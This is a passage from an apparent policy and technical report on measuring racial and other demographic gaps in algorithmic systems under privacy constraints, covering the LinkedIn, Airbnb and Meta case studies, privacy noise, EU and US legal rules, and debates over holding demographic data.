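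Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers. They used their most complicated metric, the listwise outcome test, which compares neighbours in a ranked list. Whenever a member of group a appears just above a member of group b, the test subtracts the group b member's relevance, as observed later, from the group a member's. A negative average suggests that the system ranks group b too low.

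On 40,000 synthetic searches, the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the known values. For example, a true difference of −0.2700 came out as −0.2698. This is good evidence that the encryption does not distort the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that PPRE can detect racial bias, because race was unrelated to outcomes in the synthetic data. A faulty version that gave every member another member's race probabilities would also have passed the test.

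LinkedIn has also reported two tests on real systems. In the first, it used the listwise outcome test on a program that ranks members and found no significant evidence that the program placed historically marginalised groups too high or too low in the top six positions. The second test measured how well a program that recommends items to members put the most relevant items at the top of each member's list. The confidence intervals for all six racial groups overlapped, so LinkedIn classified the bias as low.

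These findings are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they sound. LinkedIn treats overlapping intervals as a pass, which misses some differences that a direct test would detect. Osoba and colleagues report the pass-or-fail results but not the estimates or the interval widths, so readers cannot tell a small gap from a shortage of data.

The intervals also cover only sampling error, not errors in the race probabilities, which may be larger and do not shrink as the sample grows.

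Uncertain race probabilities also tend to shrink the measured gap. If a member's surname and postcode fit several groups about equally well, the member's result counts almost equally towards each. The effect is stronger in the listwise outcome test, which multiplies the probabilities of two neighbours. If each neighbour's true group is assigned a 70% probability, the pair counts only 49% towards the right combination of groups.

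The 82.5% limit adds to this dilution, even for members whose race LinkedIn knows from the survey. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 20% and 10%, and every member has a probability of 82.5% for their true group and 17.5% for the other. The weighted rates are 18.25% and 11.75%, so the 10-point gap appears as 6.5 points.

For the test of member rankings, LinkedIn divided members into two groups, one combining Black, Hispanic and Native American members and the other containing everyone else. Comparing six groups would have required enough data on each of 15 pairs. Merging groups made the test more sensitive to a disadvantage they share, but it could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

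PPRE leaves out people outside the US because BISG relies on US census data. It also leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. These exclusions may have had a large effect on the test of recommendations, in which every racial group scored below 80% of the average for the whole test dataset. If the members in the comparison made up half of that dataset, the other half must have scored at least 1.5 times as high. Osoba and colleagues think the geographic restrictions are the most likely explanation for the low scores. But the metric is defined to flag any group that falls too far below the overall average, so LinkedIn might have flagged all six groups.

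LinkedIn calls a third metric "equal revocation of opportunity". Osoba and colleagues describe it as a comparison of false positive rates, but their formula divides a group's false positives by all its members instead of by those with Y = 0, so it can hide a gap in those rates.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Members with Y = 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| False positives | 900 | 900 |
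| False positives ÷ all members | 9% | 9% |
| Usual false positive rate | 18% | 10% |

LinkedIn's version reasonably measures how often a group's members suffer a false positive, but it isn't comparable with false positive rates from other studies. The product team could easily fix this by encrypting, for the second sum, a 1 for each member with Y = 0 and a 0 for everyone else, instead of a 1 for every member.

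### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb needed labels for perceived race to find out whether its hosts turned down Black guests more often than white guests. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company got these labels from an outside research partner for Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020.

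Airbnb first counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and how many they rejected. It then adjusts these counts to achieve k-anonymity, meaning that every guest's row matches those of at least k − 1 others. If one guest has one acceptance and one rejection, and another has one acceptance and two rejections, Airbnb can record both as having one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. It may drop a guest whose history is too unusual to group with others.

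Airbnb replaces the guest's ID in each row with a random number. It sends the partner a file with this number and the guest's first name and profile photo, encrypted so that only the partner can read it. People at the partner organisation, not software, judge each guest's race and return this label with the random number. Airbnb joins the labels to the blurred counts and deletes the random numbers.

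If all the guests with the same counts are white, anyone who knows a guest's booking history can still work out that she is white. Airbnb therefore changes one label at random in any such set.

Basu and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 experiments for each of many combinations of settings to test how this protection affects measurement. With k = 5, the smallest change in the acceptance gap that Airbnb could reliably detect rose by up to 20%, so detecting a change of the original size would take up to 1.44 times as much data. The method also underestimated changes. In simulations with 400,000 requests, the average measured effect was 3.4% too small with k = 5 and 11.3% too small with k = 100. More data would not remove this bias, which is one reason to keep k low. The team concluded that k = 5 was workable.

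Project Lighthouse found a gap. Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that the project compared how often guests succeeded in booking a stay in 2021, using a random sample of 750,000 requests. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the results for 2021 and 2023.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
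| Success, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Difference | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Airbnb emphasises that the difference in failure rates nearly halved. The ratio fell much less, so a Black guest's request was still over a third more likely to fail than a white guest's. The company credits changes such as making it easier for guests to qualify for bookings that don't need a host's approval. Those changes helped every group, and the figures do not show whether hosts who still decided on requests themselves discriminated less.

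### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's system uses its measurements to change who sees an advertisement. The company built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had accused it of discriminatory advertising. VRS compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it, using

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the actual audience|,

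where each group's share is its share of impressions, or times someone sees an ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%. VRS then changes the ad's bids in Meta's automatic auctions to bring the two audiences closer together.

Meta uses self-reported gender and estimates race with BISG. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system counts impressions by group in batches and adds random noise to each batch. The program that adjusts the bids receives these noisy measurements and a summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's self-reported gender or estimated race.

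The settlement requires an outside reviewer, currently the consultancy Guidehouse, to check Meta's compliance. For example, racial variance must be no more than 10% for 81% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions. Imana, Shen and colleagues point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) that Meta pays the reviewer, although the Department of Justice must approve the choice. Guidehouse receives totals for each ad, some with noise added, and recalculates the variance from them. It cannot inspect the underlying records, so it can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but not in its counts.

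Imana and colleagues therefore tested VRS from the outside. They ran pairs of identical ads and labelled only one in each pair as a housing ad, which turned VRS on. They targeted the ads using lists of North Carolina voters, with only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, so they could tell viewers' race from Meta's reports on where people saw each ad.

In each of 18 pairs, the racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with VRS. This weakens the result, because those ads were likely to come out close to the estimate. In a separate check that supports the finding, Black people made up 43% of the voters whom Meta matched to accounts and 42% of the audience for the ads with VRS.

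Across all 36 pairs, including those for gender, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In several of the pairs examined by group, both groups saw the ad less. The official measure can't detect this because it compares shares of impressions. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by gender if the eligible audience were half male and half female.

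Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labeled an ad for a hair product as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, compared with 43% to 44% when they labeled it as a housing ad and 60% to 65% without VRS. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests the extension had much less effect than the legally required system for housing ads.

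The table compares the three companies' systems.

| | LinkedIn's PPRE | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | Meta's VRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of race labels | BISG and survey answers | People at an outside partner | BISG |
| Whom people have to trust | Two teams within LinkedIn | Airbnb and its partner | Meta, with a reviewer who sees only totals |
| Where the data changes | Survey answers, before the calculation | Booking counts and some race labels | Counts of impressions by group |
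| Main finding | No significant gap in two systems | Black guests less likely to succeed in booking | Lower variance for housing ads, but higher costs |

The contrast between LinkedIn's finding and Airbnb's is weak evidence about which company treats people more equally, because the two systems measured different things with different labels. It does show that a privacy-protecting measurement can detect a real disparity if the labels are good and the sample is large. Basu and colleagues had rejected BISG for Project Lighthouse because they found in early research that it was too inaccurate to measure the acceptance gap precisely.

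### What privacy noise does to small groups

The same amount of noise distorts a small group's result more than a large group's. Suppose 100,000 people answer a survey and 1,000 of them say they are Native American. LinkedIn's randomised response would leave about 947 of those answers unchanged. It would also move about 1.05% of the other 99,000 people, or 1,042, into the Native American category, so more than half the people with that label would belong to other groups.

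If a system had an error rate of 20% for Native Americans and 10% for everyone else, its error rate for people labelled Native American would be only 14.8%. The effect on PPRE as a whole is smaller because most of its race data comes from BISG. But the noise gives members of small groups more privacy, since anyone who saw the label "Native American" would know it was probably false.

An evaluator can correct this distortion because the probabilities of a change are known. If s is the chance that an answer stays the same and m the chance that it moves to one particular other category, then

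corrected count = (count with the label − m × count for everyone) ÷ (s − m).

The evaluator applies this correction to the number of people and to the number of errors, then divides the corrected number of errors by the corrected number of people. The resulting error rate is right on average but less precise. The next table shows its standard error for the 1,000 Native Americans and for a group of 50,000 people with an error rate of 10%.

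| ε | Labels changed | Standard error, group of 1,000 | Standard error, group of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 1.3 points | 0.13 points |
| 4.5 | 5.3% | 1.7 points | 0.14 points |
| 2 | 40.4% | 5.5 points | 0.20 points |
| 1 | 64.8% | 15.3 points | 0.38 points |

With an ε of 1, the large group's result is precise enough for most purposes, but the small group's is too imprecise to be useful. A company that wants strong local privacy may have to recruit many more people from its smallest groups or give up on measuring them.

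Adding noise to totals can cause similar trouble. The formula that Timmaraju and colleagues give for the standard deviation of the noise in each batch is

√(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε,

where δ is a small allowance in the privacy guarantee. Meta has not disclosed its ε or its batch size, so the following values are only an illustration. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7 impressions per batch. Over ten batches it grows by a factor of √10, to about 31. For an ad with 1,000 impressions, that is 5% of the count for a group with 600 impressions, but more than the entire count for a group with 30.

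In this illustration, the noise would also make fair ads look unfair. Even if an ad reached four racial groups in exactly the right proportions, its measured variance would average about 5%, because any random deviation from those proportions increases it. For an ad with 100,000 impressions in batches of the same size, the average would be about 0.5%.

Noise also makes outside checks harder. Imana and colleagues warn that Meta could attribute a discrepancy between its figures and an auditor's to privacy noise. They also question what the noise protects, since BISG is public and anyone with a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. The second objection is weaker for LinkedIn's survey answers, which nobody could calculate from public data. Publishing ε and the batch size would let an auditor work out how large a discrepancy the noise could cause.

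### Trusted third parties

A company could avoid elaborate encryption by giving its records to an outside organisation that already holds the demographic data or collects it. That organisation would join the two files, calculate the results, publish only totals and delete the joined file. The Dutch statistics office did something similar for the audit of the student-grant agency when it linked student records to countries of birth and produced tables.

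The third party can calculate any metric, check the data for mistakes and use exact labels. In contrast, Osoba and colleagues found that testing software for two parties who exchange encrypted data cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software for one party. The exchange itself can cause bugs that tests of either side alone will not reveal.

The disadvantage is that one organisation may hold all the data. Airbnb reduced this risk by giving its partner names and photographs but no booking results. Basu and colleagues still rated it likely that a malicious employee of the partner could match profile photos to public ones and so attach a race label to a named person. They considered removing identifying features from the photographs, but this could make it harder for people to judge race.

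An outside organisation is not necessarily an independent check. Guidehouse works outside Meta but has to rely on the counts that Meta supplies. A third party with access to the original records could check far more, but it would also see more personal data.

An evaluator can also split the records among separate organisations so that none holds all of them. Job seekers in the earlier European survey rated this privacy arrangement highest. Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that Meta has taken this approach for a fairness survey, in which outside organisations help process encrypted answers.

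### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that a program generates, usually to resemble real ones. The people in these records do not exist, but synthetic data does not necessarily avoid the privacy problem, because a program can reproduce the relationship between race and errors only if it has learned that relationship from somewhere.

If the program that generates synthetic records is trained on real records linking race to errors, someone must first have collected and joined the sensitive data. The synthetic copies might then let more researchers study the results without seeing the real records, but they cannot replace the original measurement. They may also be least reliable for small groups, because the program has few examples of them to learn from.

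If the program has only separate files, it must rely on an assumption about how they are related. A single synthetic dataset would therefore give only one of the many gaps consistent with the files, while Ramineni and colleagues reported the whole range.

Synthetic data is more useful for testing the measurement method. LinkedIn used it to check that encryption did not change its results, and Airbnb used it to find out how much its anonymisation would reduce precision. In both cases the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it into the data. LinkedIn could also generate members whose race does affect their ranking and check how large the bias has to be before PPRE detects it.

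## Legal limits and objections to holding demographic data

Encryption and trusted third parties can limit who sees demographic labels, but an organisation still needs a legal right to collect or infer them. The law may require it to look for discrimination but forbid it to ask for the information it needs to do so. The EU and the US handle this conflict differently, and both changed their rules in 2026.

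### The European bias exception

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Processing includes collection and storage. The special categories are data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation (GDPR, quoted in CED, 2026).

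Sex and age are not among the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, so a European bank can compare its error rates for men and women under the regulation's ordinary rules. It needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid this requirement, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the estimate is meant to reveal it.

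The exception for detecting and correcting bias in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a.

| Who wants to use the data | Type of system | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
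| Provider | High-risk | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer | High-risk | No | Yes |
| Provider or deployer | Other AI systems and models | No | Yes |

A provider develops a system or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An employer that buys hiring software is a deployer and can now rely on the exception to test the software with data on applicants' ethnicity, which previously only the vendor, as the provider, could do.

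The change matters because some biases arise only when a system is in use. Barocas and colleagues point out that a laboratory test leaves out how staff respond to a system's output. If recruiters override the software more often for one ethnic group, the employer is better placed than the vendor to detect this. The European Union also gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from using public services.

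The exception applies only as far as the processing is strictly necessary. An organisation must also meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it means for an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The evaluator must consider alternatives first |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security | For example, codes must replace names |
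| Strict, documented access controls | Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the labels |
| No access for other parties | The organisation may not pass the labels on |
| Deletion once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later test may need new labels |
| A record of why the data were necessary | The organisation must be able to justify its choice |

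An evaluator can often meet the first condition, since synthetic data cannot reveal a relationship between ethnicity and errors that nobody has measured. The ban on access by other parties is harder to comply with, especially when an outside organisation holds the labels, and it doesn't specify whether a contractor working for the company counts as another party. Independent researchers and journalists are usually neither providers nor deployers, so they would need a different exception, such as consent.

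The permission already applies, but the duty to detect and correct bias does not yet. Providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For everyone else, Article 4a "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction", so a company can still choose not to look for gaps.

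The EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test. Article 4a permits an organisation to use sensitive data deliberately to test for bias. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes it from a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, which would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

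### American lending

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, but a regulation under the Act restricts lenders' collection of data they could use to check for it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The list does not include age, so a car lender can compare approval rates by age from its own records, but it normally has no record of applicants' race or sex.

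Mortgages are the main exception. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask applicants for a loan to buy or refinance their main home about their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation C separately requires many mortgage lenders to report race, ethnicity and sex to the government.

Applicants may decline to answer, but the lender must then record their ethnicity, race and sex as far as possible from their appearance or surname, and must warn them that it will do so. The lender must treat a video application as if the applicant were there in person. American mortgage data therefore combine self-reported labels with labels that lenders assign to people who declined to provide them. An evaluator should analyse the two kinds separately where the records distinguish them, since people who decline may differ from those who answer.

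A lender may also ask about race or sex for a voluntary self-test of its compliance with ECOA. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results privileged, which generally prevents regulators and people suing the lender from obtaining them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*, a lender whose test shows that a violation probably occurred keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action.

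Loans to small businesses have their own reporting rule, which the CFPB cut back in May 2026. According to the CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version drops data on prices and reasons for denial, as well as detailed racial and ethnic subcategories. Evaluators therefore won't be able to use these reports to check whether some groups pay more, or to find a gap that affects Vietnamese but not Indian business owners. Lenders must comply by 1 January 2028.

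### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A lending policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. For decades, the regulation under ECOA allowed claims based on such effects when a policy had no legitimate business justification. In April 2026, the CFPB removed this "effects test" and said that there is no disparate-impact liability under ECOA. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

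According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concluded that the words "on the basis of" in ECOA do not refer to an action's effects, and the change carries out executive orders. On this reading, a lender whose model rejects far more Black applicants does not violate ECOA unless it intended to discriminate. A gap in rejection rates might still help to prove intent, but the lender has less legal reason to look for one.

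The same rule prohibits lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, so it removes a possible remedy for disparities as well as a reason to measure them.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, filed the first in May with three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, which sells software for testing models for bias. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations filed the second on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing at that point.

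States can set their own rules, so lenders may still need to compare outcomes across groups. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender could therefore be required by state law to avoid unequal effects while federal law still prevents it from asking most borrowers for their race.

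### Inferred race in insurance

Some insurance regulators would let companies test for racial gaps without asking customers their race. Xin and colleagues describe emerging frameworks under which insurers could use any race data they have, or infer race by accepted statistical methods if they have none. Their examples are Colorado's draft testing framework under the law SB21-169 and New York's regulatory guidance in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7.

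Inferring customers' race avoids asking them an intrusive question, but the test result then depends on how accurate the inference is. Xin and colleagues found that using inferred race instead of self-reported race can make a gap look larger or smaller. Suppose an insurer has a true gap of 4 percentage points and the inference exaggerates it by 30%. The measured gap would be 5.2 points, and a regulator with a 5-point limit would wrongly flag the company. An error in the opposite direction could hide a gap that exceeds the limit.

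### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, takes the opposite approach to inferred labels. An employer may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

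Under the city's guidance, auditors may not fill gaps in the data with inferred race or sex. They instead leave people with unknown demographics out of the ratios and state how many there were. This avoids the errors of inference, but the published ratio may describe only a minority of applicants. For example, if 6,000 of an employer's 10,000 applicants did not state their race, the ratios for race would cover only the other 4,000.

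| | White | Black | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Selected | 1,000 | 900 | 2,400 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% | 40% |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But suppose half of the unknown applicants are white and half are Black, and the tool selected 1,500 of these white applicants and 900 of these Black applicants. With them included, the selection rates would be 50% for white applicants and 36% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72, which fails the rule.

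Readers can see from the number of applicants with unknown demographics that most of the data are missing, but not that these applicants fared differently. Publishing their selection rate of 40%, which is below that of both known groups, would alert readers to the difference. An employer could do this without asking anyone for more information.

Few employers appear to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

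Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Why organisations lack the data

Legal restrictions explain only some of the missing demographic labels. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in related roles. Some had no access to personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and use it to check for discrimination. The interviewees raised questions that permission to collect data would not settle, such as how to define the categories, how to obtain meaningful consent, and whether a private company should infer someone's race.

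The workshops that Madaio and colleagues held with product teams point to similar obstacles within companies. Both the workshops and the interviews involved too few people to show how common each obstacle is.

People may also withhold demographic information. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Article 4a may help a European company whose lawyers had blocked the collection of this data, but it does not require managers to ask for it or users to provide it.

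### The case for holding the data

Supporters of collecting demographic data make three claims, each of which critics dispute: that overall results can hide the harm AI systems do to some groups, that finding this harm requires demographic labels, and that organisations will fix it once someone has measured it.

#### Do hidden gaps cause harm?

Hidden gaps have affected decisions about healthcare, jobs and student grants, and they also occur in less obvious areas, such as object recognition. Barocas and colleagues cite a study by DeVries and co-workers that tested six systems on photographs of household items from fifty countries. All six were substantially less accurate for lower-income countries and households. A single accuracy figure for all the photographs would not have shown which groups the systems served worse.

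A gap between groups isn't necessarily unfair, as some critics point out, since a difference in case mix or base rates can produce one even in a good system. This is close to the CFPB's position that ECOA covers intended discrimination but not unintended effects. But an organisation has to find a gap before it can investigate the cause. And a borrower who should have received a loan suffers the same immediate harm whether or not the discrimination was intended. The Dutch government apologised and paid compensation over its student-grant agency's risk scores, even though the scores did not use ethnicity.

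Ragnedda and Ruiu raise a different problem, which they call "bias laundering". An institution turns a political choice about what a system should predict into a technical target. Auditors then assess the system against compliance metrics, which gives the choice the authority of an audit when it reaches the public. A statistically balanced system could still enforce a punitive welfare policy or carry out surveillance that nobody should have automated, and more demographic data would only help it pass the audit.

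This is a good argument against treating equal results as proof that a system is acceptable, but a weaker one against collecting demographic labels. Ragnedda and Ruiu's main example is the American health program that predicted costs instead of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the effects of that choice only because they knew each patient's race. Labels can help reveal a bad objective if the evaluator also compares outcomes other than the one the developers chose.

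#### Does measurement require labels?

The case for collecting demographic data is much stronger for a sample of users than for a permanent field in every customer's record. Evaluators usually cannot identify a gap between groups from totals for a whole population, so someone needs to link group membership to results for at least some people. In the earlier calculation for a group that makes up 2% of users, an evaluator needed answers from about 34,000 people to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. A company with a million users would need answers from only 3.4% of them, and it could delete the answers it didn't need for the test.

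Even a sample creates a risk of misuse. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave officials data that helped them intern Japanese Americans, and Congress suspended the law that kept individual answers confidential. Modern rules limit the purposes for which an organisation may use the data, but a later government can change those rules, and they do not prevent theft. Deleting the data protects people better because it leaves no records to misuse.

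People can still be identified after their names are removed from a file. Suppose an audit file records the postcode, age and sex of 10,000 people, and whether a system flagged each of them for fraud. With 20 postcodes, 50 ages and two sexes, there are 2,000 combinations, an average of five people for each. If the file also records ethnicity, and one ethnic group has only 100 members who are equally likely to have any combination, about 95% of them will have one that no other member of their group shares. A neighbour who knows these facts about a woman in that group, and knows that she is in the file, can probably find her record and read whether she was flagged.

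People in small groups therefore face the greatest risk of identification, but their results are also the hardest to measure without more data. An evaluator can reduce the risk by removing details the test does not need. If the file contained only ethnicity and the system's result, the neighbour would have 100 records to choose from.

Another objection is that the categories themselves can do harm. A form may offer some people no accurate answer, and American mortgage lenders must try to assign a race to people who have declined to state one. Letting people choose several categories, describe themselves or refuse would partly address this, but it would also produce smaller groups and more missing data. Sometimes a different attribute would work better. Wang and colleagues note that dialect may matter most in a test of software that detects toxic language, although a legal audit might still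 need to examine race.

Consent is harder to reconcile with accurate measurement. Article 4a rests on a public interest in correcting bias and does not require the consent of the people concerned. A critic could object that members of a minority have to give up control of sensitive data because a company built a faulty product. The best reply is that if people who suffered errors are less willing to respond, relying on voluntary answers can hide the gap an evaluator is looking for. But this justifies at most a carefully limited sample, and an evaluator could first try paying people to take part and explaining the purpose.

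#### Does measurement lead to repair?

After *Gender Shades*, all three companies it audited released more accurate gender classifiers. After Airbnb began measuring its gap in booking success, it reported that the gap had narrowed. These two cases do not show how often measurement leads to fixes, because organisations that fix a problem have a reason to publicise it. Barocas and colleagues also note that developers do not usually disclose their own disaggregated evaluations.

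Outside evaluators may be more credible, but they often have fewer resources and can only observe a system's outputs. They cannot test systems that have no public outputs. New York City's experience shows that a law requiring audits may change little if employers can decide that it does not apply to them and officials rarely detect violations.

American lenders' self-test results are privileged if the lenders correct any violations they find, a condition meant to make measurement lead to repair. The CFPB's new position weakens this incentive, because a lender that discovers an unintended gap may now conclude that it has found no violation, and could then keep the result private without correcting anything.

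The Mortgage Bankers Association raised the opposite concern in New Jersey, that a duty to close gaps will lead lenders to treat people differently because of their race. Some remedies do carry that risk, such as setting a separate approval threshold for each group. Other remedies don't use race in decisions. For example, developers can change the outcome that a model predicts (as Obermeyer and colleagues did), collect better training data, or drop an input that has no good justification. They still need demographic labels to check whether the change worked.

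Someone outside the organisation may also have to demand repair. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to check whether people can obtain relevant information, challenge the data and classifications about them, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy. They also want audits to count the burdens that a system shifts to the people it is used to assess, such as the time an applicant spends appealing. A system might have equal error rates for two groups while one finds it much harder to get errors corrected.

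### Who holds the labels, and for how long

The options balance these risks differently. The table compares the legal arrangements above with two options from earlier sections, LinkedIn's encrypted tests and Sony AI's FHIBE dataset of volunteers' photographs.

| Arrangement | Permitted purpose | Retention | Access | Say of the people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bias exception | Detecting and correcting bias | Until correction or the end of the retention period | Authorised people only | No consent needed |
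| US mortgage data | Monitoring discrimination | At least 25 months | Lenders and regulators, with a public version that omits names | Can decline, but the lender may record a guess |
| US lender's self-test | Checking compliance with ECOA | At least 25 months | The lender, while the privilege applies | Can decline, but the lender may record a guess if it gave notice |
| LinkedIn's encrypted tests | Measuring racial gaps in its own systems | Deletes member-level test records after each test | Two teams, neither with a readable joined table | Can opt out |
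| FHIBE | Testing AI systems | Until a participant withdraws | Outside evaluators as well as Sony AI | Consent, payment and a right to withdraw |

EU law sets a deadline for deleting demographic data, while US law requires lenders to keep their records for a minimum period so that regulators can inspect them. Deleting data early protects people better if someone steals it or the government changes its policy, but keeping it longer makes it possible to check an organisation's claims and test whether a fix lasted.

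An organisation can get some of the benefits of both keeping and deleting demographic data by deleting the individual labels but keeping the group counts, error rates and test code. An auditor could then check the arithmetic, but not whether the original labels were correct. To test an updated system, the organisation would need to ask a new sample for their demographic data, or invite people from the old sample who had agreed to further contact. That costs more than keeping everyone's labels indefinitely, but gives people another chance to refuse.

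Access to the labels involves a similar trade-off. If only the company can see them, fewer people can leak them, but the public has to trust the company's account of the results. An independent organisation could collect the labels and publish group results without giving the company anyone's individual answer, as He and colleagues propose for hiring. In Europe, such an organisation would probably need to rely on applicants' consent instead of Article 4a, and its results could then be skewed by who chooses to answer.

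Of these arrangements, FHIBE gives the people measured the most control, but volunteers' photographs cannot show what happened to a particular bank's applicants. In the others, people can at most decline or opt out, and have no formal role in choosing the categories, the metric or the gap that would require action. The AI Act's separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights does not guarantee them such a role. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that it only encourages the participation of affected groups "where appropriate", and argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. For a disaggregated evaluation, that could mean agreeing with them in advance which groups to compare, when to delete the labels, and what the organisation must do if it finds a gap.
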